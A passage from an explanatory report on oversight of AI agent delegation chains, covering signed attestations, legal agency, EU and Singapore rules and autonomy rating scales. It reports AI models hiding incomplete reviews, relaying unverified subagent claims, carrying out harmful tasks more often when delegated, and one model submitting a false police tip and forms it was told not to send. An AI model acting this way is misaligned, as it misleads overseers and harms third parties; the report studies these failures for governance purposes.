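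Smyth and colleagues also ran six of the models with and without subagents. More of the reviews covered every file when the agents had to delegate, but depending on the model, 83% to 100% of the reviews that were still incomplete didn't disclose the gap. The researchers note that Anthropic acknowledges that Claude Opus 5 "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them", so in B's position it could sign whatever C told it.

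An attestation is therefore safer when it is based on records that the agent can't write. Liu and Yu (2026), in *Attesting Outputs and Delegation Ancestry in Multi-Agent AI Systems*, built a system in which the software that runs the agent signs a fingerprint of each output, using a key the agent never holds. When one company's agent hires another's, both companies sign a record of the handover. If only the hired company signed, a thief who stole its key could claim that any other company had hired it.

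In a test with 30 tasks on one computer, every genuine chain passed verification, a forged one failed, and the signatures added about 42 milliseconds to tasks that took 771. Liu and Yu say that after something goes wrong, an investigator can use the signatures to establish which company released an output and whether the company above it had authorised the handover. The signatures don't show whether the output was correct or safe.

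Every signature in a chain can be valid even when the original request hasn't been met. Suppose the hotel's agent leaves the nut allergy out of the caterer's order. The caterer's agent delivers exactly what was ordered, the hotel's agent compares the lunch with the order and signs, and the booking subagent verifies the signature. All the reports are true, but the person with the allergy still gets a lunch with nuts in it. Catching the omission requires checking the lunch itself against the original request, rather than checking the hotel agent's monitoring.

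### The zone of indifference

An agent in the middle could also prevent mistakes by questioning its instructions. Tomašev and colleagues worry that it won't, because of its zone of indifference, the range of instructions it carries out without scrutiny. They want agents to recognise when a request breaks no rule but is ambiguous in context, and then challenge the sender or ask a person to verify it.

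There is now some evidence that being a subordinate widens the zone. *Delegated Misalignment* (Ying, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 49 harmful tasks, such as stealing private data. Each model first got the tasks directly. Then one copy of the model, under pressure to get the job done, received the task and could delegate it to another copy, which saw only the first copy's instructions.

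| Model | Carried out in full, asked directly | Carried out in full, through delegation |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 15 of 49 | 38 of 49 |
| Qwen3-Max | 7 | 31 |
| GPT-5 | 11 | 18 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 12 | 14 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 12 | 10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 2 |

GPT-5 carried out 30 of the tasks when it took orders from a more permissive model. Delegation made Claude safer, mostly because the copy in charge refused to pass the tasks on. These models now have newer versions, and the pressure on the first copy may explain part of the effect. Clearly harmful tasks are also an easier test than a missing allergy, because the subordinate has something to object to.

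Ying and colleagues also tried adding accountability tracing. With it, DeepSeek passed along 3 harmful tasks instead of 32, but GPT-5 carried out 26 instead of 18.

### When something goes wrong

In Tomašev and colleagues' framework, the response to a failure depends on whether its effects are reversible. If a hotel cancels a booking that cost nothing, the planning agent may give the job to another agent. If a failure occurs in an irreversible, critical task, the work must stop at once or go to a human.

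This is a sensible rule, with two weaknesses. A chain can satisfy it just by stopping, without any person making a decision. It also applies only after somebody has noticed the failure, which is hard when agents report success before they have finished. Tomašev and colleagues separately require agents to get explicit confirmation before irreversible or high-consequence actions. This protects the person better because the deposit is still in their account when they are asked.

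For long chains, they add a "liability firebreak". At certain points, an agent must either accept full liability for everything that happens further down or stop and ask the human for renewed authority. Asking for renewed authority creates a human approval point. Accepting liability could let the chain run to any length, provided somebody is willing to pay for the damage.

*Intelligent AI Delegation* proposes a framework that Tomašev and colleagues did not test experimentally. Other researchers have since built parts of it. *AESP* (2026), a payment protocol for agents, matches the framework's requirements one by one with working mechanisms, including eight fixed checks on each transaction, commitments signed by both sides, and a queue where transactions wait for human review. Liu and Yu's signatures cover some of the reporting. Neither *AESP* nor Liu and Yu's work shows that chains built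 this way make fewer mistakes or leave people in better control.

### Authority and autonomy

Authority is what an agent is permitted to do. Autonomy is how far it acts without the person's involvement, and limiting the first doesn't limit the second:

| | Asks a person before acting | Acts without asking |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow permission | An agent that may spend 20 euros on stationery and gets a yes each time | The caterer's agent reading the dietary notes |
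| Broad permission | An agent with access to all the company's accounts that gets a yes for every payment | Claude Code in bypass mode |

Dantuluri and Sundi's security standard illustrates the difference. Under it, a system is well governed if an agent can't exceed its delegated authority even when an attacker controls everything its model produces. That is a good standard for security. But an agent controlled by an attacker is entirely outside the person's control, and it can meet the standard while doing damage within its permissions. For example, if the 1.5 actions that remain open to it include paying a hotel, it can pay the wrong hotel.

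Tomašev and colleagues also want delegators to set an agent's role, boundaries and level of autonomy separately when assigning a task. Within the same boundaries, an agent may have to follow a strict specification or may be free to break up the goal and pursue parts of it as it sees fit.

A very narrow permission can amount to a person's approval of an action, but only if the person wrote it. If a person lets an agent pay only 3,600 euros to one particular hotel for one particular package, the agent can only pay or not pay, and the person has in effect approved the booking. In the file-access example, however, the person chose only the first row, and the planning agent, the booking subagent and the hotel's agent chose the other three. As permissions shrink down a chain, AIs make more of the choices that narrow them, so the caterer's agent can have a tiny permission that no person considered.

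Limits can still reduce autonomy, depending on what happens when an agent reaches one. Suppose the hotel's agent needs the guests' arrival times, which its token doesn't cover:

- The file server refuses, and the agent guesses or gives up. The chain is no less autonomous than before, though it may do the job worse.
- The booking subagent, whose own token covers the whole folder, issues a wider one. An AI has made the decision.
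- The request goes to the person, who decides. For this action, the chain is at L4 towards them instead of L5.

All three can start from the same token with the same restrictions, so a rater can't read the autonomy level off the permissions.

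## Legal duties when an agent appoints another

Tokens and signed reports help establish which program did what, but not who has to pay if a program books the wrong hotel. For chains of people acting on one another's behalf, courts settle that question with the law of agency. The American Law Institute, an organisation of judges, lawyers and scholars, summarises the US rules in its Restatement (Third) of Agency. A Restatement isn't a statute, but judges often rely on it, and according to Oxford Law Blogs (2025), the three editions, which began in 1933, have substantially influenced agency law.

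### When a person appoints another person

The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006) defines agency as the relationship that arises when one person, the principal, agrees that another, the agent, will act on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control, and the agent accepts. The agent has actual authority for an action if, at the time, they reasonably believe from what the principal has communicated that the principal wants it. Authority can therefore end when the agent learns something new. For example, an event planner who hears that the meeting is off can't rely on last month's instruction to book a hotel.

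Suppose the meeting chain consisted of people. The person hires an event planner, who brings in a freelance booker to deal with the hotel. Under Section 3.15 of the Restatement, the booker is a subagent, meaning someone an agent appoints to do part of the agent's job and for whose conduct the agent is responsible to the principal.

The planner may appoint the booker only if it has actual or apparent authority to do so. According to UpCounsel's *Subagents*, actual authority may come from express permission, trade custom or urgent necessity. Apparent authority depends on what the principal has led outsiders to believe.

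If the appointment is valid, the booker's acts bind the person as the planner's would. The booker owes duties to both the person and the planner, and the planner is responsible to the person for the booker's mistakes as if they were the planner's own.

Suppose the person set a limit of 4,000 euros and the booker agreed to 4,300 with a hotel that didn't know about the limit. If the person had told the hotel that the planner was handling everything, the hotel can probably hold the person to the full price. The person can then claim the extra 300 from the planner, who can claim it from the booker. If the planner had no actual or apparent authority to bring anyone in, the person normally owes the hotel nothing, and the hotel has to pursue the planner or the booker.

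One approval at the start can therefore be legally enough. The person needn't approve the booker or even know the booker exists, because there is somebody to sue at every link in the chain. In Tomašev and colleagues' liability firebreak, an agent accepts liability for everything further down the chain, which is close to a human planner's ordinary position.

The word "subagent" is misleading here. When a manager hires an assistant for the company, the law treats them as coagents, not as agent and subagent, because both work for the company. The manager isn't automatically liable for the assistant's mistakes. A software subagent runs under the same operator as the agent that started it, so its closest human counterpart is often the assistant rather than a legal subagent such as the freelance booker.

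### Why the rules don't carry over to software

Both parties to an agency relationship must be persons, which in the Restatement means humans, organisations and other entities that can have rights and obligations. Under a comment to section 1.04, computer programs are "instrumentalities" of the people who use them, and a malfunction has the same legal consequences as the malfunction of any other tool.

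This changes the meeting chain considerably:

| Link | If every party were human | With software agents |
|---|---|---|
| Person to planning agent | Principal and agent | A person using a tool |
| Planning agent to booking subagent | Agent and subagent, or two coagents | One part of the tool starting another |
| Booking subagent to hotel's agent | A contract between the person and the hotel | The same contract |
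| Hotel's agent to caterer's agent | A contract between the hotel and the caterer | The same contract |

The last two links are still legal relationships because the hotel only sold the person something and never worked for them, but the first two no longer are. There is no longer a planner who owes the person 300 euros, and the planning agent can't take the planner's place because it has no money and no one can sue it. The person might have a claim against the company that supplied the agent, but that depends on the contract and on consumer law, and suppliers often limit their liability.

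The person will probably still have to pay the hotel. Nearly every US state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, under which two programs can form a contract even if no human knew about or reviewed what they did. The contract can therefore be valid even if the chain has no approval points. A signed mandate is useful mainly as evidence of what the person had authorised.

Courts have so far looked to the company or person behind the software for legal responsibility. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline's chatbot had wrongly told a customer he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight. The airline in effect argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements, but a Canadian tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to pay. In *Mobley v. Workday* (2024), a US federal judge let a job applicant pursue a claim that Workday, the company whose software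 screened applications for employers, had acted as the employers' agent.

Deciding what a company knew is harder when only its software was involved. Oxford Law Blogs explains that between people, the law generally treats a principal as knowing what its agent learned in the course of the agent's duties, so a hotel is treated as knowing about a guest's nut allergy if the guest tells the receptionist. The tool theory gives no clear answer when a booking subagent tells the hotel's software agent instead.

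Singapore's Court of Appeal faced a similar problem in *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), after trading software sold cryptocurrency at about 250 times the market rate. To decide whether the seller had knowingly exploited a mistake, the majority considered what the programmer knew when writing the program and afterwards. That works for a program with fixed rules, like the one in this case, but nobody specifies beforehand what a language model will agree to.

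Some legal scholars want to borrow from agency law without making software a legal person. Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI Is the Law of Risky Agents without Intentions*, propose judging AI systems by objective standards of conduct, which don't require finding an intention inside a program, and holding the people and companies that build and use them responsible. Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, uses agency law to identify the problems but doubts that the usual remedies of paying, monitoring and penalising agents will work on software that acts very fast and in great numbers.

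Neither proposal puts anyone like the human planner in the middle of a delegation chain. The nearest equivalent would be a company that agrees by contract to take responsibility for every agent its own agent calls.

### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act (2024) assigns duties to companies according to their role. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority, except for personal, non-professional purposes, so somebody who has an agent book their holiday isn't a deployer.

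The duties on oversight and supply chains apply to high-risk systems. Annex III of the Act lists uses such as recruitment, credit scoring and some police work, and Annex I covers AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Neither annex covers booking a meeting room, so a hiring chain is a better test. Suppose an employer's orchestrator gives 300 applications to a subagent, which passes 20 to a testing company's agent for online interviews, and a recruiter sees a shortlist of five.

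None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start for Annex III systems in August 2026, but the EU postponed them by amending the Act. The amending regulation came into force on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley, and the new start dates are 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems (Data Protection Report, 2026).

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for their tendency to trust it too much, override or reverse its output, and stop it. The oversight measures must suit the system's risk and level of autonomy.

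The duty covers the relationship between the system and whoever oversees it, however many agents the system contains. One approval at the start would not satisfy it, because oversight has to be possible during use. But Article 14 doesn't generally require approval, so an L5 chain could comply if a competent person was watching it, could understand what was happening and could stop it. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as finding a face in a crowd, where two people must verify a match before the deployer acts on it, though some police and border uses may be exempt.

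In the hiring chain, the recruiter's approval of five names is an approval point, but the recruiter must also be able to override the software's rejection of the other 295 applicants. A recruiter who can't see those applicants has no practical way to do that. The stop button is also a problem, because the employer can halt its own subagent but may only be able to ask the testing company's agent to cancel.

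**Article 25** requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with whoever supplies its components, tools or services, setting out the information and technical access the provider needs. Suppliers of free and open-source tools are mostly exempt. This is the only one of the three articles that covers the party receiving the work, and it seems to assume that companies choose their suppliers in advance. If an orchestrator finds a testing agent by reading its Agent Card and starts using it a second later, the orchestrator's provider would have no such agreement with the testing agent's supplier, unless standard terms on a website count as one.

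A company can also become a provider by changing what a system is for. An employer that uses a general-purpose assistant to rank job applicants may take on all of a provider's duties. In a chain of agents, an orchestrator might make that change itself by handing the ranking to a general research agent. The employer would probably still be responsible, even though none of its staff had decided to use the agent that way.

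**Article 26** applies to the link between the deployer and the system it uses. The employer must follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, keep the logs it controls for at least six months, and suspend use if it sees a serious risk. It must assign oversight to "natural persons" with the necessary competence, training and authority, so an AI manager like Seymour wouldn't count. Approval at the start would again not be enough, because the employer must monitor the system for as long as it uses it.

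Each company in a chain therefore has duties for its own system, and little besides the written agreement connects the companies. If the testing company's agent appointed another agent to mark the interviews, the employer would have no right under these articles to approve the appointment.

### Singapore's framework for agentic AI

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in January 2026. The framework is voluntary and, unlike the EU's AI Act, deals specifically with agents. Companies that follow it limit an agent's risks before deployment, keep people accountable, add technical controls and help end users act responsibly.

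For accountability, the framework recommends checkpoints where a person must approve an action. Companies should consider them for high-stakes actions, irreversible actions (such as payments, permanent deletions and sending communications), unusual behaviour, and anything the user has asked to approve. Approval requests should be short but give enough context, and companies should train approvers and audit whether the oversight works. This is sensible because Claude Code's testers rarely refused a dangerous command.

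The framework also covers several agents working together. Agents that behave well alone may interact badly, so companies should test the whole system as well as each agent. Each agent should have its own identity, tied to a supervising agent, a user or a department, and shouldn't have more authority than the person it acts for. Attenuated tokens limit authority in a similar way.

Checkpoints suit delegation well because they attach to an action, wherever in the company's chain it occurs. A payment to the hotel needs a person's approval whether the planning agent or a subagent three layers down makes it. One approval at the start would not be enough for an action on the list, unless the company decided that approving a plan also covered its payments.

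The list is too broad. If sending communications always needs approval, a booking subagent that writes to thirty hotels needs thirty approvals, so it becomes almost useless or its user starts approving messages without reading them. The framework leaves companies to decide which messages need approval. It also can't help with an agent run by a company that ignores it.

### A false tip to the Philadelphia police

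Both frameworks can be applied to an incident from July 2026. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which its models did things they shouldn't have on real websites. In one, Claude Haiku 4.5 was assigned to invent and perform example tasks on randomly chosen webpages. On one of those pages, the Philadelphia police asked for information about an unsolved murder.

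The model filled in the form as a witness who recalled seeing "someone matching the description" near a street named on the page. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic* (2026), the page did not describe a suspect. The model left the name and contact fields empty.

Nothing in the published accounts suggests that subagents were involved. They describe one model working through webpages in an automated test. The chain was therefore short, and the length of a chain is not what kept people out of this one:

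| Date (2026) | What happened | Who knew about the tip |
|---|---|---|
| Before the test | Anthropic wrote rules for the model | Nobody; there was no tip yet |
| 18 July, 11:27 p.m. | The model submitted the tip, and the police system marked it as spam | No person |
| 28 September | Anthropic discovered it | Anthropic |
| 7 October | Anthropic told the police, by the police account | Anthropic and the police |

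The dates are from ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026). Anthropic's own report dates the notification to 8 October. The first person known to have seen the action worked for the sender and saw it 72 days after it happened, during a review of old test records.

Whoever wrote the test's rules gave a kind of pre-approval to a class of actions without knowing which websites the model would visit. The rules barred the model from buying things, opening or logging in to accounts, giving out personal data and submitting "anything destructive", but left it free to send forms. In relation to Anthropic's staff, the model operated at L5, and at about level 8 on the 1978 scale, since they learned of the tip only by going through the records.

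In a related test, the model was told to fill in forms and stop before the last step. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation that Claude submitted several forms by mistake because it expected another confirmation page. The approval point existed only in the instructions, so it depended on the model's judgment. Software that blocked the submit button would have removed that dependence.

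The EU's oversight duties would not have applied to the tip. The test took place before they start, it involved an American police force, and filling in forms on random websites isn't on the high-risk list. If a similar duty had applied, it would have fallen on Anthropic, as both provider and deployer. To meet it, somebody would have needed to be able to notice and stop the model during the test, and a list of rules at the start would not have been enough. Keeping logs for six months, as under Article 26, would have preserved the evidence but not prevented the tip.

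Singapore's framework fits the case better, though Anthropic had no obligation to follow it. A sender can't take back a form sent to the police, so sending one calls for an approval checkpoint. The framework's advice to limit an agent's access in advance might have worked even better, since a test of form-filling can use imitation websites. Anthropic later did something similar by switching off live internet access for its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring catches such behaviour.

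The law of agency would be easier to apply if a human employee had sent this tip. Pennsylvania makes it a crime to pretend to give the police information about an offence while knowing that one has none. Claude can't commit a crime, and there is no sign that anybody at Anthropic knew of the tip when the model sent it. Anthropic thinks the model was only producing example content. Under Ayres and Balkin's approach, that would be irrelevant, and the test would be whether a careful company would let a program submit forms on random real websites.

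The police hadn't agreed to take part in a test, and Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that they didn't know about the tip until Anthropic contacted them. Anyone can send a message through their form, and a person reviews tips before they go to investigators, but the spam filter stopped this one before that review. The department called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable".

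Both frameworks place their approval and oversight duties on the organisation that builds or runs the agent, and neither gives the recipient of an agent's message a say. The closest provision in the AI Act is a separate duty in Article 50, which requires systems that deal directly with people to be designed so that those people know they are dealing with an AI. The Slovenian regulator AKOS confirms that the recent delay doesn't cover this duty, so it has applied since August 2026. The duty would be of limited use to a police force reading an anonymous web form. If the tip had passed the spam filter, an officer would have received an invented sighting on a real street, with no name to check and no indication that a program had written it.

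## Rating each link: proposals with more than one scale

L5 is an accurate rating for the model that sent the false tip to the Philadelphia police. But it leaves out that nobody could withdraw the tip, what else the model had permission to do, and how long it would be before a person looked. A single grade for a whole chain leaves out even more, and no rule for combining ratings can recover that information. Several proposals from 2026 therefore use more than one scale.

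### Separate scales for separate questions

Osmani argues that most debates about coding agents confuse how much a person lets one agent do on its own with how well that person coordinates many agents. The proposal rates these on separate axes, called agency and orchestration. An agent low on the agency axis suggests actions and waits, while one at the top pursues a goal by itself and returns with evidence. The orchestration axis runs from a single agent to an orchestrator that takes jobs from a queue and involves a person only when something fails.

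Osmani then combines both axes into one ladder with levels from 0 to 5, which brings back the original problem. A programmer who leaves one agent to pursue a goal all night is at level 3, while one who runs several agents in parallel and answers all their questions is at level 4, despite supervising much more closely. Osmani advises engineers to choose the level for each task based on the risk and how easy the work is to undo. One of the suggested measures, the average number of agent actions per human instruction, suits delegation chains well. The scale comes from practice, and Osmani reports no test of it.

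Zheng and colleagues rate a system's capability separately from what the company allows it to do, which they grade on five levels from A1 ("hands on") to A5 ("mind off"). ExxonMobil's reviewers assign these levels through a risk process that the company had already run for two years. Besides the system that repairs drilling data, they rated one that helps engineers with about 20,000 oil-field reports a year. In this second system, a supervising agent passes each question to a specialised subagent. It could work at A3, but the company allows only A2, where it gives advice and people do the rest, because wrongly sized equipment is hard to correct once it is down a well.

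Both systems are in real use, though Zheng and colleagues don't measure whether the ratings prevented any mistakes. A3 is also rather broad, since it covers both actions that a person approves and actions that nobody approves but somebody can reverse. A payment that the person confirmed and an unannounced reservation with free cancellation could both be rated A3.

*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) includes delegation in its scale. An agent at A2 acts only after human approval or an equivalent outside confirmation, one at A3 acts alone within limits, and one at A4 may also pass limited authority to agents below it. The scale has no level for a planning agent that starts subagents freely but has to ask a person before every payment.

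*Safe Bilevel Delegation (SBD)* (2026) gives each link a number between 0 and 1 for the share of decision authority that the subagent receives. At 0 the subagent only recommends, and at 1 it acts without review. In between, the system blends the subagent's choice with a standard one. Blending makes sense for dividing up an investment portfolio, but not for actions that can't be done in part, such as booking a hotel.

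### Act, ask or stop

A delegation envelope is the set of actions an agent may take without asking. Armesto and Kolb (2026), in *Toward a Science of Intent*, define it by four tests:

- **Meaning (σ):** the action is what the person asked for.
- **Evidence (ε):** it rests on sources the organisation accepts.
- **Method (π):** it follows a permitted procedure.
- **Authority (ι):** the agent has the right to take it.

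If A is the set of all actions open to the agent, the envelope D is:

D = {a ∈ A : σ(a) ∧ ε(a) ∧ π(a) ∧ ι(a)}

An action *a* belongs to the envelope only if it passes all four tests. The agent acts alone inside the envelope, asks at its boundary, and either refers the matter to someone with authority or does nothing outside it. In Armesto and Kolb's example, an agent rebooks a trip after a meeting moves. It may hold a fare without asking if the flight is domestic, the cabin is the same and the extra cost is at most 200. It asks when the extra cost is close to 200, and it needs approval to buy the ticket.

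The formula has no middle category, since an action either passes the tests or doesn't. A version with probabilities is more useful here:

Pr[σ(a) ∧ ε(a) ∧ π(a) ∧ ι(a)] ≥ α(R(a))

R(a) is the severity of the action, and α is the confidence required, which never falls as severity rises. Suppose the booking subagent is 95% sure that a hotel passes all four tests. If the company requires 90% confidence for a reservation with free cancellation and 99% for a non-refundable payment, the subagent can reserve the room but has to ask before paying.

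An organisation may allow certain steps individually but forbid them in combination. For example, a company may let somebody draft payment instructions and approve payments, but not do both for the same payment. Armesto and Kolb therefore add a test for the whole sequence. In a delegation chain, that test has to cover the combined actions of several agents.

Armesto and Kolb have not tested the framework, and both are executives at a company that develops tools of this kind. The closest evidence is *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026), which gave ten models 156 short scenarios, each with a request and a proposed action. The models could act, ask for permission, ask for a missing fact, or refuse. Three computer-science students labelled the same scenarios, and all three agreed on only 79, so people don't agree on which response is right.

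Every model asked the user less often when carrying out a task with tools than when only judging a proposed action. One model's rate fell from 47.5% to 4.2%. The two settings differed in several ways, so the cause is unclear. When Pochampally gave three of the models explicit written rules, they were 97% to 100% accurate.

This is encouraging for envelopes, because the models were much better at following clear rules than at guessing what people wanted. But the test involved single agents, and someone has to write the rules, which users did poorly in the permission-policy study mentioned earlier.

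### One row per workflow

In *The Security Autonomy Matrix*, Zeltser (2026) proposes a table for companies' security teams, with a row for each workflow in which an AI's mistakes would be damaging or hard to reverse, such as removing phishing emails from staff mailboxes. Each row lists the AI's autonomy, who answers for its actions, where a person can step in, what harm remains possible, and what would reopen the decision.

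Zeltser sets autonomy separately for reading, writing, sending, spending and deleting, on five levels:

| Level | Who does what |
|---|---|
| L0 | A person does everything |
| L1 | The AI recommends, and a person acts |
| L2 | The AI acts after a person approves |
| L3 | The AI acts alone within set limits |
| L4 | The AI acts alone, and a person audits it afterwards |

One of Zeltser's invented rows covers old firewall rules. The AI may read them at L4, switch off at L3 any that have been unused for 90 days, and delete them only at L2. The network security lead is accountable for the workflow, and the row expires after six months. In a summary for SANS, a security training organisation, Zeltser calls the step from L2 to L3 the biggest jump, because the AI no longer needs approval for each action.

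If one action combines several kinds, the lowest level applies. For example, an action that changes a system (L3) and notifies a customer (L2) requires a person's approval. Taking the lowest level failed for whole chains, but it works here because all the permissions apply to the same action.

Zeltser has two rules that matter for delegation. An agent may not use another agent to do anything it couldn't do itself, so one that may only draft messages can't hand its drafts to one that sends them. And if an agent reads untrusted content, its costly or irreversible actions should stay at L2 or lower, or have tighter limits. The booking subagent reads hotels' websites, where an attacker could plant instructions, so a person should approve its payments or its spending limit should be tight.

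Zeltser gives no trial results, and acknowledges that few products can hold one kind of action for approval while letting others run.

### How consent weakens along a chain

*Consent Chain Degradation in Embodied Multi-Agent Systems* (Haklidir, 2026) shows how consent gets less specific, less valid and less suited to the circumstances as robots delegate. In its example, a patient agrees to "daily care" from a robot nurse. The nurse passes the medicine round to a pharmacy robot, which has a bedside robot give the patient a pill. The patient never agreed to medication, and the bedside robot doesn't know what the patient said.

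Haklidir proposes a severity score, Γ, from 0 to 1, with weights that each field would choose for itself. In the hospital example it is:

Γ = 0.4 × irreversibility + 0.2 × age of the consent + 0.2 × depth + 0.2 × ambiguity

The age is a fraction of 8 hours and the depth a fraction of 5 links. Giving the pill has an irreversibility of 0.6, the consent is 3 hours old, the robot is 3 links down, and the ambiguity is 0.3:

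Γ = 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 3/8 + 0.2 × 3/5 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.495

This is above the example's threshold of 0.45, so the robot has to ask the patient again. Moving a pillow scores 0.215, so the robot can do it without asking again. Actions with an irreversibility of 0.7 or more always need fresh consent.

The score can distinguish the self-approving chain from the forwarding chain. Suppose the booking subagent, two links down, wants to make a partly refundable payment (0.6) four hours after a request with an ambiguity of 0.3. The score is 0.24 + 0.10 + 0.08 + 0.06 = 0.48, so the subagent has to ask. If the person has just approved this hotel at this price, the age and ambiguity terms fall to about zero and the score drops to 0.32. Approval by the planning agent wouldn't lower the score, because Haklidir counts only human consent.

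Haklidir acknowledges that the weights are guesses. Under these weights, one more link adds 0.04, the same as 96 minutes of waiting, but nobody has shown that the two are equally bad.

Another measure, scope creep, is the share of an agent's permitted actions that fall outside the original consent. If the caterer's agent may do four things and the person agreed to three of them, scope creep is 0.25. Haklidir also proposes that robots should not pass consent on unless the person allows it. That is a cautious default, but users of the planning agent would probably allow it once and forget about it.

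Haklidir worked through three scenarios on paper and has not built the system. The proposals compare as follows:

| Proposal | What it rates | Who decides | Trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Osmani | How far one agent goes, and how many agents run | The engineer, for each task | None reported |
| Zheng and colleagues | What a system can do and what it may do | The company's risk reviewers | Two systems in use, without measured benefits |
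| Armesto and Kolb | Whether each action may go ahead | The organisation that writes the rules | None, though Pochampally tested a similar sorting on single agents |
| Zeltser | Each kind of action in each workflow | The person accountable for the workflow | None reported |
| Haklidir | How far consent has weakened for an action | Software, using weights that people choose | Three scenarios on paper |

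### The meeting, link by link

These ideas can be used to rate the meeting example. Suppose the person sets a limit of 4,000 euros and asks to approve the hotel. The booking subagent finds one for 3,600 euros, the planning agent forwards its request for approval, and the person approves. The hotel gives full refunds for two days. It discloses that its agent will order lunch from a caterer for at most 900 euros, that an events manager at the hotel approves the order, and that the hotel can cancel it until the day before. The chain takes 45 actions before the person approves the hotel and 15 afterwards.

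*Author's illustration:*

| Link | User | Level towards that user | Who approves, and when | Reversible? | Limit on authority | Can the person see it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person to planning agent | The person | L4 | The person, before payment | For two days | 4,000 euros | Yes |
| Planning agent to search subagent | The planning agent | L5 | Nobody | Nothing to reverse | Reading websites | In the log |
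| Planning agent to booking subagent | The planning agent | L4 | The person, before payment | For two days | 4,000 euros | In the log |
| Booking subagent to hotel's agent | The booking subagent | L4 | The person, before payment | For two days | The hotel's offer of 3,600 euros | Yes, in the approval prompt |
| Hotel's agent to caterer's agent | The hotel's agent | L4 | The events manager, before the order | Until the day before | 900 euros | Only because the hotel discloses it |

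**Longest stretch without a decision by the person:** 45 actions.

The levels come from Feng and colleagues. "The person, before payment" appears three times but refers to one decision. The lunch order is rated L4 in relation to the hotel's agent and L5 in relation to the person, who has no say in it.

The reversibility column follows Safin and Balta, who treat reversibility as a property of the action, regardless of who authorises it. They rate what an agent can do on a separate five-level scale, where level 4 covers changes that are easy to undo and level 5 covers those that are hard to undo, such as payments. This payment can be refunded in full for two days, so it is closer to level 4 until the third day, when it becomes level 5.

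### Changing one fact at a time

| Change | Cells that move |
|---|---|
| The hotel stops disclosing anything about its agent's work | All six cells for the caterer link become unknown, and the longest stretch becomes "at least 45" |
| The budget doubles to 8,000 euros | The limits of the planning agent and the booking subagent double |
| The planning agent approves the hotel instead of the person | The approver changes in three rows, the planning agent goes from L4 to L5, the person can see the hotel link only in the log, and the longest stretch becomes 60 |

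When the hotel's agent becomes opaque, the person may not know that a caterer is involved, so a rater might leave out the caterer's row. The table would then have four complete rows and look tidier, even though less is known about the chain. A row marked "unknown, may delegate further" would be more accurate for any external agent.

Doubling the budget doesn't change any level, which is reasonable because the person still approves the price. Doubling it matters much more if the planning agent approves the price, since the largest payment that can be made without a person's decision then rises from 4,000 to 8,000 euros. Changing one fact at a time doesn't show this interaction between the budget and the choice of approver.

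If the person had also asked to approve the invitations, the planning agent could have stayed at L4 after taking over the hotel decision, as in the self-approving chain, but the approver cells would still have changed. Showing the approver is the table's main advantage over a list of levels, because an AI's approval doesn't reduce autonomy from people.

### Objections

**Workload.** The table has 30 cells for one meeting, and rating the 156 agents in the earlier example the same way would take 936 cells. Zheng and colleagues warn that people may ignore an overly complex framework or apply it inconsistently, and Armesto and Kolb concede that writing detailed rules can shift work to reviewers.

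Subagents with the same permissions can share a row, however, which would reduce the 156 rows to about four, one for each layer. Zeltser recommends starting with two or three workflows, which makes the work manageable within a company. Inconsistent ratings are harder to fix, because some cells require judgment, and Pochampally's students often disagreed even about single actions. The approver and the spending limit are easier to rate consistently, since a rater can usually read them from the software's settings.

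**Links that appear during a run.** An orchestrator may start agents that nobody listed, so the table can be out of date within a minute. It is best to rate what agents are allowed to do, with a single row covering any subagent the orchestrator could start.

*Bounded Agents* (2026) proposes a way to enforce such a row. Each session gets a budget with six ceilings, including limits on delegation depth, the number of irreversible effects and computing cost. The surrounding software tracks the budget across the chain, and the ceilings can only fall as agents delegate. If the ceiling is one irreversible effect, a second non-refundable booking fails, whichever subagent attempts it.

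For slower changes, Zeltser gives every row an expiry date, after which any level above L2 drops to L2 until the accountable person renews it. A new model version also reopens the decision. But these rules don't cover the hotel's agent, which could switch caterers the day after the rating.

**Use by buyers and regulators.** A buyer choosing between two agents wants to know which is more autonomous, and two tables may not give a clear answer. The scales themselves add to the confusion. *Defining AI Agents* prints several rival ones, and the newer proposals reuse the same labels for different things:

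| Scale | A person approves consequential actions | The agent acts alone within limits |
|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues | L4 | L5 |
| Zheng and colleagues | A3 | A4 |
| *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* | A2 | A3 |
| Zeltser | L2 | L3 |

A buyer who mistakes an L4 rating on Zeltser's scale for an L4 on Feng and colleagues' scale would expect a person to approve payments, but a person only audits them afterwards.

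Buyers and regulators need only part of the table. A regulator could require a person's approval for every irreversible payment and check only the rows that involve such payments. Singapore's framework already attaches its checkpoints to actions in this way. A buyer could ask how much money can leave the account without a person's decision.

A single score can also mislead. In Pochampally's test, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite agreed most with the human labels, but when it had to act, it asked the user in only 4.2% of tasks. Pochampally advises evaluators to report such measures separately.

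Sellers would probably fill in their own tables, some of them generously. But an outside body can test a specific entry more easily than an overall level. To check "a person approves each payment", a tester could have the agent buy something cheap and see whether it waits for a person to approve the payment.
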